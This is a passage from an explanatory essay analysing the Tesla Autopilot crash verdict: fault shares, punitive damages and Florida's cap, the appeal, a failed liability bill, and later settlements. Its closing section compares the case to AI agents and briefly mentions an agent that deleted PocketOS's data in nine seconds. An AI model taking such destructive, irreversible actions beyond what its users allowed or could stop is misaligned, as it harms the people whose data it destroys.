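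Crashes that injure only the driver can weaken Tesla's incentive to take precautions. If four crashes in five were of that kind, the losses were the same size and the state had a bar, Tesla's average payment would fall to $8.5 million a crash, and it would adopt neither precaution. Buyers who understood the danger to themselves would pay more for a safer car, which would restore some of the incentive. But a buyer who thinks Autopilot is more capable than it is will not pay enough, and the victims argued that its name and marketing encouraged that mistake.

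### What the punitive award adds

Punitive damages can correct for a defendant's small share of fault. They avoid the problem Holmström identified because total payments can exceed the loss, so Tesla can bear the full loss while McGee still owes his share.

A punitive award of $86.4 million would have brought Tesla's total to $129 million, the whole loss. The jury awarded more than twice that. Before a crash, though, Tesla's incentive to spend on safety depends on how likely it thinks such an award is. The last column shows how likely the award must be for the $60 million road limits to pay for themselves, assuming Tesla always owes its 33%.

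| Punitive damages | Tesla's total | Percentage of the loss | Chance needed for road limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $42.6m | 33% | – |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $85.1m | 66% | 41% |
| Three times Tesla's share | $170.3m | 132% | 14% |
| The jury's $200 million | $242.6m | 188% | 9% |

In 2019 Tesla had little reason to expect even a 9% chance of punitive damages, because Florida courts had "all but eliminated" them in suits over defective cars, according to a ruling that the Washington Legal Foundation quotes. If companies now see such awards as a real possibility, the verdict may do more for safety than Tesla's 33% share of the fault could alone.

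The award could also lead Tesla to spend too much on safety. If Tesla expected to pay $242.6 million for every crash like this, it would spend up to $1.88 to prevent a dollar of harm. That amount would be about right if Tesla paid nothing in 47% of similar crashes, but nobody knows the true proportion, and Tesla pays something in the cases it settles.

The jury also did not set the punitive award to make up for McGee's share. For punitive damages, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so a developer that was only careless would owe just its percentage of the compensatory damages. The victims' lawyers pointed to Tesla's net worth of roughly $77 billion and accused it of hiding crash data. Missy Cummings, one of their expert witnesses, said on a Bloomberg podcast that jurors had understood the punitive award as a response to the missing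 data, although the judge had ruled that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages. If Cummings is right, the award gives companies a reason to preserve their records, which helps victims prove their claims but does not directly make drivers more attentive.

The jury also did not say which complaint persuaded it, so carmakers cannot tell from the verdict whether road limits, a camera or different warnings would have avoided liability.

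### The dispute over the cap

Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Tesla had asked her to use only its own $42.6 million share, for a cap of $127.7 million. It also argued that the Constitution allows no more than $42.6 million in punitive damages here because the compensatory damages are already large.

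These choices matter most for developers with small shares of the fault. The table shows the most a developer could pay in total, as a percentage of the loss.

| Developer's share | Punitive multiple of its share needed to reach the whole loss | Cap equal to its share | Cap of three times its share | Cap of three times the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 | 66% | 132% | 333% |
| 20% | 4 | 40% | 80% | 320% |
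| 10% | 9 | 20% | 40% | 310% |

If punitive damages are capped at three times the developer's share of the loss, they can make it face the whole loss only when its share is at least 25%. If they are capped at the share itself, the share must be at least 50%. Under either cap, the largest possible punitive award shrinks as the developer's share falls, which is when the most correction is needed.

Tesla reasonably replies that a cap based on the whole loss would let a defendant responsible for 1% of a $300,000 loss owe $3,000 in ordinary damages and $900,000 in punitive damages, which punishes one party for another's conduct. Such an award is hard to defend as punishment. A legislature that wanted to correct for shared fault could instead set the extra payment equal to the uncollected part of the loss. That would avoid both the 300-to-1 ratio and the need to prove gross misconduct.

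### The appeal and the failed bill

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Alabama and Georgia. On July 9, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's own share, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

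The appeal partly depends on a similar case. Jeremy Banner died in 2019 while driving a Tesla Model 3, and in February 2025 a Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) stopped his estate from seeking punitive damages. It held that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. Tesla says the federal courts must follow that ruling. Judge Bloom thought the cases differed because Banner's estate seemed to have offered no evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them.

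In its brief, the Chamber argues that the verdict gives companies a reason to leave safety features out, since nobody would have sued Tesla on these theories over a car without driver assistance. This is a serious objection if the system saves many lives, because the manufacturer cannot charge other road users for the protection it gives them. But a company can also reduce its liability by adopting precautions. In the example above, adopting both would cost $75 million a year, and a company that earned more than that from Autopilot would rather pay for the precautions than drop the system.

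Florida's legislature considered a bill, Senate Bill 1616, that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee on March 13, 2026, but its sponsor can file it again. Since the jury had to find gross misconduct to award anything beyond the 33%, the bill could have removed most of the incentive that the verdict created.

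### What Tesla did afterward

Tesla had refused an offer to settle the case for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). The refusal cost it money only because of the punitive damages. Without them, it would have owed $17.4 million less than the offer, before legal costs.

Tesla has since settled other cases. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway in 2023, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. His brother, a passenger, was badly hurt and also sued. A passenger usually bears no fault for the driving, so a rule that bars an at-fault driver's claim would not bar the brother's. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), also reports a June settlement over a pedestrian's death involving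 Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system.

The verdict may have made Tesla more willing to settle, but Tesla had settled many such cases before. In the Mendoza case, Tesla may also have wanted to keep Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot from a jury, because the judge had ruled that they could support a claim. The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla is paying more per crash than before.

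There is even less evidence that the verdict changed the design. Four days after the verdict, Cummings said that Tesla had added the word "supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving because of lawsuits, but that change came before the verdict. Tesla also faced other pressures. It avoided a halt to its sales in California over its marketing of Autopilot, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and federal safety regulators have been investigating its cars. Even a clear change in the design would therefore be hard to attribute to this verdict alone.

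### How far the case applies to other AI systems

A driver supervising Autopilot and a person supervising an AI agent both have to watch a system that usually works, and both tend to stop watching. A developer can keep an agent away from live databases, much as a carmaker can keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The developer can also check whether users read an agent's requests before approving them. NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, joined the Chamber's brief, so companies outside the car industry evidently think the case could affect them.

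But McGee broke traffic laws that every driver knows, and he admitted that controlling the car was his job. Jurors may give someone like the restaurant owner less than McGee's 67% of the fault, and the companies more. An agent's user may also have no time to step in, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds.

In other cases, however, the companies' share of fault may be split among more companies. Tesla bore the whole 33% because it was both developer and deployer. If a jury had assigned 20% to a model developer and 13% to the company that sold the product, the developer would have owed $25.8 million of the $129 million loss. Even the largest punitive award allowed under a cap of three times that amount would have left the developer's total below the loss.

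Product law also fits a car better than an AI agent, which courts may not treat as a product. The Key Largo victims were killed or physically injured, whereas someone who loses business records may recover nothing, however fault is divided.
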